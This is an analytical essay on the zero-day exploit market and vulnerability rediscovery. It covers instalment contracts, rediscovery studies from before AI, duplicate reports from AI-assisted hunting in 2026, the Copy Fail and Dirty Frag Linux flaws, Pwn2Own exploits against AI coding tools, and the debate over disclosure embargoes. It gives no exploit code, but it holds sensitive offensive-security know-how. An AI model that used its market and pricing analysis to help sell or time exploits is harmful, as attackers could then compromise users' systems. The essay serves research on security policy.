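Buyers often spread the payment over several months, so the seller bears part of the risk of rediscovery. Under the June 2025 contract, Williams would receive $300,000 first, then two payments of $100,000 each. Hacking Team had agreed to the same 60/20/20 split ten years earlier for a $39,000 exploit against Flash, a browser add-on. Ellis reports that, according to Shwartz, buyers in larger deals pay part of the price on acceptance and the rest over three to six months.

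If somebody else finds the flaw and the maker patches it, the exploit stops working and the remaining instalments may stop too. Suppose this has the same chance, r, of happening each month. The seller can then expect:

expected payment = first payment + the sum of each later instalment × (1 − r)^m

Here m is the number of months between the first payment and that instalment. For a hypothetical $500,000 sale, the result depends on both the risk and the schedule:

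| Chance of a patch each month | 60% at once, 20% after each of two months | 50% at once, the rest over six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $494,000 | $483,000 |
| 10% | $471,000 | $426,000 |
| 30% | $419,000 | $336,000 |

The payment schedule hardly matters at a 2% monthly risk, but at 30% a seller on the longer schedule loses about a third of the price on average. The true loss is larger because the buyer normally pays nothing during negotiation and testing. If those take a month at a 30% risk, the seller has a 30% chance of losing the whole sale before the first payment.

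The formula assumes that a second finder reports the flaw and the maker fixes it immediately. If the second finder keeps it secret instead, the seller still receives every instalment, and the buyer loses exclusivity without knowing it.

Instalments also protect the buyer from a seller who might take the money and then tip off the maker or sell the exploit again, so buyers will probably want to keep paying this way even if flaws start getting fixed sooner. A seller can respond by asking for a larger first payment, charging a higher total price or keeping a spare flaw ready.

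### Have prices responded to AI?

People in the trade disagree about this, and those who have written about it have something to sell. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, argues that discovery has not become a commodity, meaning a product whose quality is the same whoever sells it. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek points out that the highest broker offers rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and are now $7 million to $9 million. He argues that if discovery had become a commodity, the new supply would have pushed these prices down.

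Vlcek accepts that easily found flaws have lost most of their value. Everyone who gives the same public model a simple request gets much the same answers, so nobody has exclusive knowledge of these flaws. He thinks this makes flaws that only one party can find more valuable, a view that also helps sell AISLE's product.

Claudia d'Antoine, who runs the offensive security company Margin Research, sees a more general change. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) defines a "half-day" as a zero-day in software that AI models search so heavily that the flaw can't be expected to last. It is named for being halfway between a zero-day and an "n-day", a flaw that is already public. For a short time, a half-day is worth as much as any other zero-day. The seller has to find it, build the exploit and deliver it quickly, and the customer has to decide sooner whether to use it.

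Her evidence is mostly indirect. The number of published vulnerabilities has risen steeply in almost every major operating system and popular application, and some of the best exploit developers now work for AI companies. She gives no prices, and she notes that the number of published vulnerabilities does not closely track the number of useful exploits.

These two views lead to the same conclusion about easy flaws in neglected software, but they conflict over products such as iPhones and Chrome, which are the most expensive targets and among the most heavily searched. Vlcek takes the high prices as evidence that exploits for these products are still scarce. If d'Antoine is right, the exploits buyers pay for should work for less and less time before they are patched. An exploit with a 2% chance of being patched each month lasts 50 months on average, while one with a 10% chance lasts ten. A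 buyer would pay far less for the second unless each month of access became more valuable.

Vlcek's price series can't show whether AI has changed what exploits sell for. His top figures match Crowdfense's 2024 offers, and models were still poor at writing exploits at the start of 2026, so the series ends before most of the change it is meant to measure. It also combines offers from different brokers for different products, and a broker can advertise a price of $9 million without ever paying it.

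Even a record of actual sale prices would be hard to interpret, because makers hardened their products over the same years. Paganini (2019) reported that Zerodium's offers for Android exploits had overtaken its iPhone offers for the first time, and quoted an explanation that Android's security was improving with every release. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) also named better security as a possible cause. On the day of that change, Zerodium also cut its one-click iPhone offer from $1.5 million to $1 million, and its founder told reporters that iPhone exploits had flooded the market. Better defenses may therefore have raised the Android offer, while greater supply, by the broker's own account, lowered the iPhone one. If AI makes each flaw cheaper to find but an exploit chain needs more flaws, the price of the chain could rise or fall.

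A Chrome exploit from August 2026 is more informative about costs. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes how XBOW, a security company, chained three flaws to take control of a Windows computer when the user opened a web page. One researcher built the exploit in six days by directing AI agents that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The AI charges were about $40,000. He estimated that a team of four would once have needed six to nine months. Google paid XBOW $250,000, its highest reward for a Chrome exploit.

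The six days followed months of preparation, and XBOW's first full Chrome chain had taken two months. The $40,000 covers only the final run and excludes wages. Even so, complete chains against a well-defended browser have clearly become much cheaper to build. Brokers may not be paying less for them, though, especially if RAND is right that labor has little influence on the price.

The case also partly supports d'Antoine. One version of the chain nearly failed because Google already knew about one of the flaws. XBOW had built the exploit from interchangeable parts and had backups, so it replaced the affected part. A seller without a backup would have had a broken product before the buyer began testing. A single case doesn't show how often such collisions happen.

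Comparing the terms of similar sales before and after 2026 would provide better evidence. If half-days are common, contracts should cover shorter periods, and sellers should demand more money upfront or promise replacements more often. If prices fell for exploits of ordinary business software but not for phone exploits, that would fit Vlcek's view better.

The account of Mark Dowd, one of the best-known exploit developers, suggests why such evidence may never become public. Ellis paraphrases a 2026 interview in which Dowd said that his former company, Azimuth, which later became part of Trenchant, did almost no ordinary selling. It took new customers only through introductions from existing customers it trusted, and even agencies of close US allies had to convince it that they would handle the tools responsibly. Public price lists therefore probably miss much of the top of the market. A newcomer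 who builds an excellent exploit chain with AI may also be unable to reach the customers who pay most.

Dowd thinks AI threatens researchers like him less than the hype suggests, according to the notes to Security Conversations' *Mark Dowd on AI hacking, exploit chains, zero-day sales* (2026). Ellis, who draws heavily on Dowd's work, expects AI to make simple flaws cheap and to widen the lead of experts on the hardest targets. XBOW's chain fits this fairly well, since an expert chose the targets and decided which pieces to join. But the agents did much of the searching and wrote the first drafts of the exploit, so the expert's share of the work is shrinking.

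Dowd also said some customers want a result and don't much care how the supplier achieves it. Ellis cites a March 2025 US indictment alleging that i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. Brokers offer far more than that for a phone exploit.

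## How often flaws were found twice before AI

A seller who waits six months for the last instalment runs the risk that someone else will find the flaw in the meantime. A government that keeps a flaw secret may run the same risk for years. Researchers tried to measure this risk long before AI could search for flaws. Their estimates range from below 1% to above 20%, mostly because they counted different things over different periods.

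### Whether reporting flaws does any good

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which he presented in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005, questioned whether finding and reporting flaws makes anyone safer. When a maker releases a patch, attackers learn about the flaw too, and they go after everyone who is slow to install the patch. If the finder keeps quiet and nobody else ever finds the flaw, those attacks never happen. Silence does harm only if an attacker finds the flaw independently. The attacker can then use it in secret until somebody notices, and the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if:

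p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Here p_r is the chance that an attacker ever rediscovers the flaw, C_priv is the damage from secret attacks, and C_pub is the damage from attacks after the flaw becomes public. If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p_r must exceed 80% for reporting to be worthwhile.

Rescorla thought the real chance was far lower. He assumed that people find flaws in random order, so two people will rarely find the same one if there are very many. He also checked whether four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, were running out of flaws, and found no clear fall in the rate at which people discovered them.

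The weak point is the assumption that people find flaws in random order. Rescorla acknowledged that if everyone found flaws in the same order, a second finder would soon follow the first. A critic on a mailing list told him that long experience suggested other people do find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the question was open and that too few people had studied it.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for independent rediscoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which often name the people who reported each flaw. Of the 182 flaws with a named reporter, two or three reporters had found 14 (7.7%) independently. Ozment confirmed that these discoveries were independent by checking the reporters' publications or emailing them.

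That is a lot for a short period. A second report counted only if it arrived before the patch, which Microsoft usually wrote in less than three months. The chance that a flaw is found twice over its whole life must be higher. The 7.7% figure could be too low if Microsoft left some second reporters out of its bulletins, or too high if it merged two slightly different flaws into one.

Ozment also explained why people don't find flaws in random order. They use similar tools, and when someone invents a new technique, others try it on the same popular products. They also follow fashions. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in the graphics libraries of various operating systems.

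### Exploits that one group kept secret

Ozment could count only reported flaws. The RAND study that examined exploit prices also measured how long flaws last when the finder keeps them secret. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from an anonymous group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. Governments use the group's products.

For each one, analysts recorded when BUSBY had found the flaw. They then spent 30 to 45 minutes searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and other public sources for the same flaw. They counted a rediscovery if an outsider had made the flaw public, even if that person thought it was an ordinary bug with no effect on security. By March 2016, the 207 exploits had fared as follows:

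| What had happened to the flaw | Exploits |
|---|---|
| An outsider had made it public | 75 |
| Still secret, in software that somebody maintained | 66 |
| Still secret, in software that nobody maintained | 13 |
| A rewrite of the code had removed it by chance | 21 |
| BUSBY had made it public itself | 8 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

Ablon and Bogart reported that an average of 6.9 years passed between BUSBY's discovery of an exploit and its publication by an outsider. A quarter of the exploits lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted at least nine and a half years. These figures are based on 127 exploits with known discovery dates that were either still secret in maintained software or had become public because of an outsider. Many were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart estimated their remaining life by assuming that the risk of discovery stays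 the same every year.

The study is also well known for its estimate that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. Ablon and Bogart assumed that the owner removes dead exploits once a year, then calculated the median share that died each year, which was 5.76%. With removal every 90 days, the median was 0.87%. Over the full 14 years, about 40% of the exploits died.

People often quote the average life of 6.9 years and the yearly discovery rate of 5.7% together, but the two figures are inconsistent. If outsiders found 5.7% of the remaining flaws each year, the average flaw would last about 17 years. An average life of 6.9 years implies that they find about 13.5% a year.

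One reason for the gap is that a median doesn't reflect how many exploits died in the worst years. For 30-day periods the median was zero, because in most months no exploit died, although dozens died over the 14 years. Another reason is that the yearly calculation includes flaws that code rewrites had removed and flaws whose status was uncertain, while the average life excludes both. For a seller or a government that wants to know the risk to a working exploit, 13.5% is probably the better figure.

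Even that figure may be too low. Ablon and Bogart wanted to know how often two rival governments hold the same flaw, but they had no data on flaws that anyone else kept secret. They used public discoveries as a substitute, which they called "a weak assumption". If a foreign agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, they would have counted that flaw as still secret. The study therefore measures how soon flaws become public, and the chance that somebody else knows about a flaw must be at least as high as the chance that it has become public.

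Several smaller errors also make rediscovery look rarer than it was. A search of under an hour can miss an obscure posting. An outsider's discovery counts only from the day it became public, which may be months after the outsider made it. BUSBY sometimes published a flaw because it expected someone else to find it soon, and those cases do not count as rediscoveries. But BUSBY also withheld another 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations. Most were presumably still working, so including them would have made rediscovery look rarer.

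RAND's data are secret, so nobody outside the project can validate the findings, as RBS (2017), a company that sells a vulnerability database, objected. The data also come from a single group with its own methods and favorite targets, and it isn't clear in which direction this biases the result.

The exploits that BUSBY bought did worse than those it developed. By the end of the study, none of the nine flaws behind the bought exploits was still secret in current software. People outside BUSBY had made seven public, after an average of 521 days, and code rewrites had removed the other two. Nine exploits are too few to prove much, but the result should worry a buyer who pays for exclusivity.

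### Flaws that two people reported

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public records instead, which gave them far more flaws: 2,679 from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone operating system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They kept only flaws that the software's makers had rated high or critical, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium ones.

They counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw to the maker, whose own security team could be one of the two. In February 2011, for example, a Chrome contributor known as SkyLined reported a flaw in the browser, and a Microsoft employee reported it 11 days later. They counted each such flaw once, even if ten people reported it.

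| Software | Years | Flaws | Found at least twice | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from an October 2017 revision. The first version, in July, covered more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that 15% to 20% were found twice within a year. Herr and colleagues had relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's bug tracker, which was unreliable. Google's automated testing system, ClusterFuzz, had created many of the duplicates by reporting the same flaw more than once, and some people had also reported the same flaw twice.

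For the revision, the researchers checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and kept only those from two different parties. They also limited the Chrome data to versions released to the general public and removed Firefox records that did not meet their rules on severity and separate reporters. The rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points, Firefox's from 17.1% to 14.0%. The researchers found no similar problems in the Android data. They also dropped a thought experiment that applied their rates to the US National Security Agency's secret stock of flaws, because nobody outside government knows how those flaws differ from ordinary ones.

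The revised figures still include matches between ClusterFuzz and human reporters. That seems fair, since attackers can run automated testing tools too.

Missing records probably make the rates too low. The best-known example is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL that a Google researcher and a Finnish company found independently within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the two OpenSSL rediscoveries in the table don't include Heartbleed. Adding it would raise OpenSSL's rate above 5%. Companies also told Herr and colleagues that they often fix flaws internally without recording them, and criminals who find a flaw have no reason to report it.

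The method also counts only reports made before the patch comes out, because reporting a public flaw earns nothing. Someone connected with OpenSSL said an open-source project may release a patch within seven days, which leaves hardly any time for a second report. Android's high rate could be partly because Google took longer to patch it, although Herr and colleagues did not test this.

Other errors make the rates too high. Some bounty hunters submit the same flaw under several names. RBS found what looks like a related trick in Microsoft's credits, which list one researcher twice for the same flaw, through two different bounty programs. Staff may also merge reports of flaws that are only similar. Even genuine second finders may not be independent, since hunters watch where well-known researchers find flaws and look there too.

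Finally, the focus on serious flaws probably makes the overall rate lower than it would be for all flaws. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that hunters had rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity categories.

### Why the two studies disagree

After three months, 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws had a second finder, compared with 0.87% of the flaws in RAND's study. Herr and colleagues considered the gap striking and rejected RAND's low figures, but accepted that the two studies addressed somewhat different questions.

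The studies covered different kinds of flaws. BUSBY's developers looked for flaws that would make good exploits, and may have used methods that bounty hunters did not. Herr and colleagues included any serious flaw that anyone reported, whether or not an attacker could easily use it. The studies also covered different software. About 60% of the flaws in RAND's study were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's, while all of those in Herr and colleagues' were in open-source software, mainly browsers and phones that attract many bounty hunters. RAND found almost no difference between the lifetimes of flaws in open-source and closed-source software, so the number of bounty hunters probably matters more than access to the code.

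Timing explains much of the remaining difference between the estimates. Herr and colleagues counted from the first report, when someone else is most likely to find the same flaw, perhaps with the same new tool. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month. RAND's 0.87% covers exploits of every age, including some that had already survived for years because they were hard to find.

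RAND's data also show that new exploits die faster than the headline figure suggests. If a quarter die within about a year and a half, the risk over that time is roughly 17% a year. That is much closer to the rates for Chrome and Firefox, although those cover the time before a patch rather than a full year.

A reasonable estimate of the annual risk to a privately held exploit before AI is therefore 13% to 17%, or a little over 1% a month. At that rate, a seller could wait six months for the last instalment without much worry. The estimate is based on one group's exploits and excludes the risk that a rival secretly holds the same flaw.

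The choice of figure also changes the answer to Rescorla's question. Suppose software stays in use for ten years. At 5.76% a year, a flaw has a 45% chance of rediscovery, and reporting it is worthwhile only if secret attacks would do at least about 1.2 times as much damage as public ones. At 13.5% a year, the chance is 77%, and secret attacks need to do only about a third as much damage as public ones. Both calculations assume, as Rescorla does, that every second finder is an attacker, which favors reporting.

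### Whether flaws run out

Reporting flaws has a further benefit if it leaves fewer for attackers to find. Rescorla found little evidence that it does, but he had to rely on incomplete lists of affected versions to estimate when each flaw entered the software. Ozment instead traced each flaw in OpenBSD back through the recorded changes to its code. He chose OpenBSD because its developers search so hard for flaws that any decline in the number left should show up there.

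He counted 39 flaws in version 2.2, released in December 1997, that people discovered over the next 30 months. He then tried ten statistical models of how discoveries slow down as the supply of flaws runs out, and two fitted acceptably. The first estimated that about 4 flaws remained, with an upper limit of 18, and the second estimated about 11. These estimates imply that people had found between two thirds and nearly all of the flaws.

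Ozment did not regard this as proof, because models without any decline might also fit so few data points. He also could not measure how many people were searching, and discoveries also slow down when hunters lose interest. He later reported that a larger study he wrote with Stuart Schechter in 2006 still found discoveries in the old code falling, but the decline was slower and began later.

The rediscovery rate is also a clue to how many flaws are left. If people find 50 flaws a year at random, each flaw has a 10% chance of being found that year when there are 500 in total, but only a 0.1% chance when there are 50,000. If searches were random, the rates for Chrome and Android would suggest a fairly small supply. But searchers tend to look in the same places, so they can keep finding the same easy flaws while thousands of harder ones go unnoticed. Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rate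 could mean either that flaws are very common or that they are very hard to find. At the time, Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, while the security researcher Dan Geer thought they were scarce enough for the US government to corner the market.

Any such estimate covers only the flaws that people can find with the methods available at the time. Ozment recognized that a new technique breaks the assumptions behind his models, because it exposes flaws that earlier searchers could not practically find. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026 dates from around 1999, in the middle of the period he studied, and human searchers had missed it for 27 years.

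## How often AI users find the same flaw

Before AI, the owner of a private exploit faced a little over a 1% chance each month that an outsider would make the flaw public. In 2026, maintainers of widely used software began to complain that AI users were reporting the same flaws within days of each other, sometimes on the same day. Duplicates appear to have become common, but most of these maintainers didn't count them, so it is hard to say how common.

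### What maintainers have seen

Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel maintainer, said that the kernel's private security list was getting duplicate reports every day, "something that never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was describing cases where two people had found the same bug, possibly with slightly different tools. He also said that most reports were now correct, so the duplicates can't mainly be users passing on the same AI mistake.

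Reports to the list had also risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. That increase alone would produce more duplicates, because each new report could match more earlier ones.

On April 29, in the security mailing list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lang (2026) described duplicate reports at Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux. Several independent groups using AI models had reported the same issue while it was still under embargo. Such duplicates are more worrying than those that arrive after a fix, because they mean the issue was no longer secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, also said that different groups report the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix, according to iTNews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*.

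Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained on May 17 of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools. GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he also says maintainers spend their time telling people that a bug was fixed a week or a month ago. Some of the duplicates he describes therefore arrived after the fix. A 2017 study by Herr and colleagues excluded such late reports and found that two parties had reported 12.7% of serious flaws before the patch.

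The Linux kernel's security team makes the strongest claim, writing on its *Security bugs* documentation page that bugs found with AI are systematically found by several researchers at once, "often on the same day". The team gives no figures.

Douglas Bagnall works on Samba, a program for sharing files between different kinds of computers. In the same mailing-list discussion as Lang, Bagnall (2026) estimated on May 21 that people report "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. He added that the invalid reports so far all seem to be invalid in different ways.

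One-third is more than twice the 2017 rate, but the two rates are hard to compare. Bagnall didn't say how many bugs he was thinking of, how serious they were or how long each stayed open. Bugcrowd's hunters were already rediscovering more than a quarter of its moderately severe flaws in 2017, so the true increase may be smaller than it looks.

Still, his estimate gives a rough idea of how often a finder's report now comes second. If a third of flaws have exactly two reporters and the rest have one, every three flaws produce four reports, one of which comes second. A program that pays only for the first report would then pay nothing for a quarter of valid reports.

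All these accounts cover people who report what they find, so they don't show how often attackers already know about the same flaws. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) makes this point with a Windows bug from 2009 that at least six researchers found independently, counting only those who came forward. Attackers who run the same models on the same code probably find many of the same flaws, but they may also search for different things, since they have no use for a flaw that doesn't help in an attack. Repeating the 2017 count on 2026 records would give a much better figure, but only for people who report what they find.

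### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two Linux flaws from spring 2026 often come up as proof that AI has made secrets impossible to keep. They support a weaker conclusion.

The security company Theori announced the first, Copy Fail, in late April. It is a logic error that had been in Linux for nearly a decade, and Theori's researchers found it in about an hour using the company's AI tool, Xint Code. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, a 732-byte script could use it to take full control of almost any Linux system released since 2017. Within days, Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers.

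Tok (2026), in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability*, describes the second, Dirty Frag, which became public less than two weeks later. It also lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim built it from two flaws. One is in ESP, which handles encrypted network traffic, and the other is in RxRPC, which serves a networked file system. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat, in *Dirty Frag*, reconstruct the sequence from Kim's write-up and the public mailing lists, and iTNews adds the date on which the embargo was due to end:

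| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 29 | Kim reports the RxRPC flaw privately, and a patch for it goes onto a public mailing list |
| April 30 | Kim reports the ESP flaw privately, and a patch for it goes onto the same public list |
| Nine hours later | Kuan-Ting Chen privately reports the ESP flaw too, with a working demonstration |
| May 4 | Chen posts a different patch, which developers eventually adopt |
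| May 7 | The ESP fix enters the public networking code, and Kim tells Linux distributors about Dirty Frag under an embargo until May 12 |
| May 7 | A third party, SiCk, publishes an exploit for the ESP flaw, and Kim then publishes everything |
| May 8 | The ESP fix reaches the main version of Linux, which still has no fix for the RxRPC flaw |

The nine hours between the two finders therefore apply to one half of Dirty Frag, not to the discovery of Copy Fail. In *xfrm*, Kuan-Ting Chen (2026) confirmed reporting the flaw on the same day without knowing of Kim's report or patch. The patch was already public, so we have only Chen's word for this, but nothing suggests that it is untrue. It isn't clear that either finder used AI. Copy Fail belongs to the same family of bugs, and its publication may have led several people to examine the same kind of code. Trends in bug hunting led people to the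 same flaws in this way long before AI.

*Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) explains that the exploit that ended the embargo came from reading the public fix, after the security researcher Brad Spengler pointed out that the fix looked related to Copy Fail. SiCk had never heard of the embargo and told iTNews that no AI was involved in the discovery. The exploit was therefore not an independent discovery, and the iTNews headline is wrong to give "parallel bug discovery" as the cause.

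Laovakul and Pawanawiwat think the embargo had little secrecy left to protect. Linux developers review patches on a public mailing list, and a patch has to describe the bug well enough for reviewers to check it. Anyone reading the list could have worked out the flaw a week before the distributors heard about it. Kim had agreed with the distributors in advance to publish everything if somebody else leaked the bug, so that defenders would have at least one reliable account.

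More flaws of this kind followed, and a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) lists four variants published between May 13 and 15. These were related but distinct flaws, so counting them as four discoveries of one flaw would exaggerate the rediscovery rate. But one patch addressed all four, so a person who had kept one variant private could have lost the use of it when somebody else published another.

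### Collisions at a hacking contest

Pwn2Own, the Zero Day Initiative's contest, gives a proper count. Contestants attack current versions of listed products, and the organizers check whether anyone already knew about the bugs they used. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists the daily results of the May 14–16 contest, which included 36 successful entries. Seven relied entirely on known bugs and three more combined a known bug with a new one, so ten of the 36 entries (28%) were collisions.

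AI coding tools, which write and run code for a programmer, had a higher rate:

| Target | Working entries | Entries that used a known bug |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI's Codex | 4 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 0 |
| All other products | 26 | 5 |

A bug can be "known" to the product's maker or to another contestant. OpenAI already knew about the Codex bug, and Anthropic knew about one of the Claude Code bugs. Another Claude Code entry used the same bug as an earlier contestant. A maker that searches its own product can therefore cause a collision, just as a rival researcher can.

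The collision reduced the contestant's payout. The one who attacked Codex with a known bug earned $10,000, while two later contestants who used new bugs earned $20,000 each.

Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), by a researcher who took part in the private disclosures, reports that all the competing teams he asked had used language models at some stage. Many had used a coding agent to look for bugs, although some had mainly wanted help building the exploit or writing the compulsory paper about it. He found that the three coding tools had similar bugs because the tools rely on similar underlying developer software. Shared weaknesses in the targets may therefore explain the collisions just as well as shared search methods do.

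The contest's design probably raises the collision rate, since many skilled people target a few products with the same deadline. But five entries were withdrawn, and if some contestants pulled out because a maker had just fixed the bug they planned to use, the true rate was higher than 28%. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) reported a collision on the first day of the previous year's contest, so the 2026 figure doesn't by itself show an increase.

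*Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a second 2026 contest, held in Ireland in October, also included AI coding tools. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) puts that contest's total at 98 unique zero-days. The total doesn't show how often contestants found the same bug, because it counts each bug once.

### Why the results overlap

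A simple calculation shows how much it can matter that people who use the same model get similar answers. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws and two people each find 50 of them. The number they can expect to have in common is:

shared flaws = (flaws the first person finds × flaws the second person finds) ÷ flaws within reach of their methods

Suppose two people each find 50 out of 1,000 flaws. If they pick at random from all 1,000, they share 2.5 flaws on average. But if both use a model that can recognize only 100 of the 1,000, they share an average of 25, or half of what each finds, without searching any harder.

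The gap widens as more people search. If ten other people search in the same way, the chance that at least one of them also finds a given flaw is 40% for a flaw found at random and 99.9% for one the shared model can recognize. The 900 flaws the model can't recognize won't be found a second time until someone tries another method. An average rediscovery rate would hide this difference, and a seller needs to know which group a flaw belongs to.

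Real searches are less uniform than this, because people write different instructions, search different files and stop at different times. But using a different model may not change the results much. Jericho cites a test by AISLE, which sells an AI flaw finder, in which all eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicized, including a very small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. AISLE had already picked out the relevant code for them, which removed most of the difficulty of searching a whole operating system. The test suggests that models tend to agree about code once they look at it, but it does not show that they would all have chosen to look at that code.

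Jericho regards this as an old trend that AI has accelerated. As tools do more of the work, their users' results become more alike. Trend Micro's researcher suspects that AI is also making software more alike, because models write similar code for unrelated projects. If so, someone who finds a flaw in one product may have found it in several others.

Duplicates might become rarer as maintainers fix the bugs that today's models find easily. In a debate on the kernel's mailing list, Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, asked whether any special rule for AI-found bugs could be temporary, since a codebase contains only so many bugs. But a new model would probably let everyone find another batch at the same time, so duplicates may come in waves.

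### Flaws that other people miss

Some AI users say they rarely see duplicates. ROI AI, a business that had been reporting flaws, said in a May 20 message, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), that it had seen little evidence of them. It had sent about a dozen findings to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate.

ROI AI's run of 12 reports without a duplicate would be surprising if Bagnall's estimate applied everywhere. If a quarter of reports arrive second, such a run has only about a 3% chance. At the 2017 rate, the chance would be about 24%. But the project may not have read all the reports yet, and it might not tell a first reporter about a second one. ROI AI may also have searched code that few others were looking at. Its experience is a good reason not to apply the Samba figure to every project, but it is weak evidence for anything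 more.

Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, argues that people who rely on the same few models share the same blind spots. In her view, running a model a hundred times only gives variations of one kind of result, and human researchers are still needed to find flaws such as mistakes in a company's business rules. Sprague runs HackerOne, which earns its money from human bounty hunters, so she has an interest in this conclusion. It still follows from the arithmetic above, because a flaw the models can't find has fewer potential finders, and whoever holds it can expect to keep it longer.

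A private tool could have the same effect. Trend Micro's researcher thinks the harness, the software that directs a model through a search, may matter more than the model. He expects contestants at the next Pwn2Own to build their own harnesses, and perhaps to run models on their own machines so that nothing leaks. A company's experts found Copy Fail using the company's own tool.

The Berlin results offer some support for the idea that harder targets produce fewer collisions. All nine working entries against Microsoft and VMware products, including five separate attacks on Windows 11, used only new bugs, but nine entries are too few to confirm the pattern. Expertise doesn't prevent collisions, since the people whose bugs collided at Pwn2Own were experts too.

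### The dispute over embargoes

Embargoes protect users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and duplicate reports have made the maintainers of several projects doubt that embargoes are worth the trouble.

The Linux kernel project has gone furthest in treating bugs found with AI as public. In an earlier version of its documentation, the project told people to report security bugs privately unless they were public or trivial to discover. On May 6, Torvalds proposed treating any security bug found with AI as public, arguing that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools is, almost by definition, not secret. Kroah-Hartman agreed two days later, citing the number of duplicate reports.

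The documentation now says that bugs found with AI should be treated as public. The finder should describe the bug openly but withhold the reproducer, the code that triggers it, and give it to maintainers privately if they ask. Anyone unsure whether a bug is a security issue should still report it privately. Other undisclosed bugs can still be embargoed for up to seven days once a fix exists, or 14 in exceptional cases.

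Public reports should also save maintainers work. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* points out that people who write to a private list can't see what others have already sent. If they can check a public list first, duplicate reports will fall even if people keep finding the same flaws just as often. Future counts of duplicate kernel reports could therefore make rediscovery look rarer than it is.

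The rule is broader than Torvalds's argument for it. He was talking about standard tools and explicitly excluded anything that needs special hardware or a government's resources, but the documentation covers all AI assistance. That would include an expert using a private harness or a restricted model to find a flaw that nobody else is likely to see. The rule also depends on finders admitting that they used AI.

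Kroah-Hartman's second reason was that AI companies train later models on their models' output, which makes the findings public. The developer Greg Dahlman answered this kind of worry by arguing that embargoes last at most 14 days, far less than the time it takes to train a new model, so a model is unlikely to reveal a flaw to another user before the embargo ends. Duplicate findings by people searching separately are much better evidence for the new rule.

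Other maintainers lean toward the same view. Jeremy Stanley of the Open Infrastructure Foundation wrote in April that he was tempted to stop working under embargo on anything found with a language model. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle, whose message ROI AI quotes, wrote that the developers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, three programs that look up internet addresses, also seemed to agree.

Peisach objects that a bug anyone could find is different from a bug everyone knows about. Someone still has to look in the right place, and announcing the bug tells many more people where that is. Bagnall's estimate supports this objection. If people report a third of Samba's valid bugs more than once, two thirds have only one known finder. Publishing those bugs immediately would tell attackers about flaws that many of them may not know about.

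Bagnall makes a different argument for coordination. Language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an exploit, so it has become more important for everyone to release the patch at the same time, especially to protect against low-skilled attackers. The Decoder describes a researcher, Anand, who used a model to turn published patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced specialists days. James (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, saw SiCk's exploit as another sign of how quickly people can now turn a fix into an attack. If a model can write the exploit from a description alone, the kernel's policy of holding back the reproducer won't delay attackers for long.

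How much this matters depends on how fast users install patches. Bagnall works with engineers whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades of OpenStack, which runs large cloud systems, while their own workstations update smaller programs automatically. Announcing a flaw immediately does far less harm to users whose software updates itself the same day.

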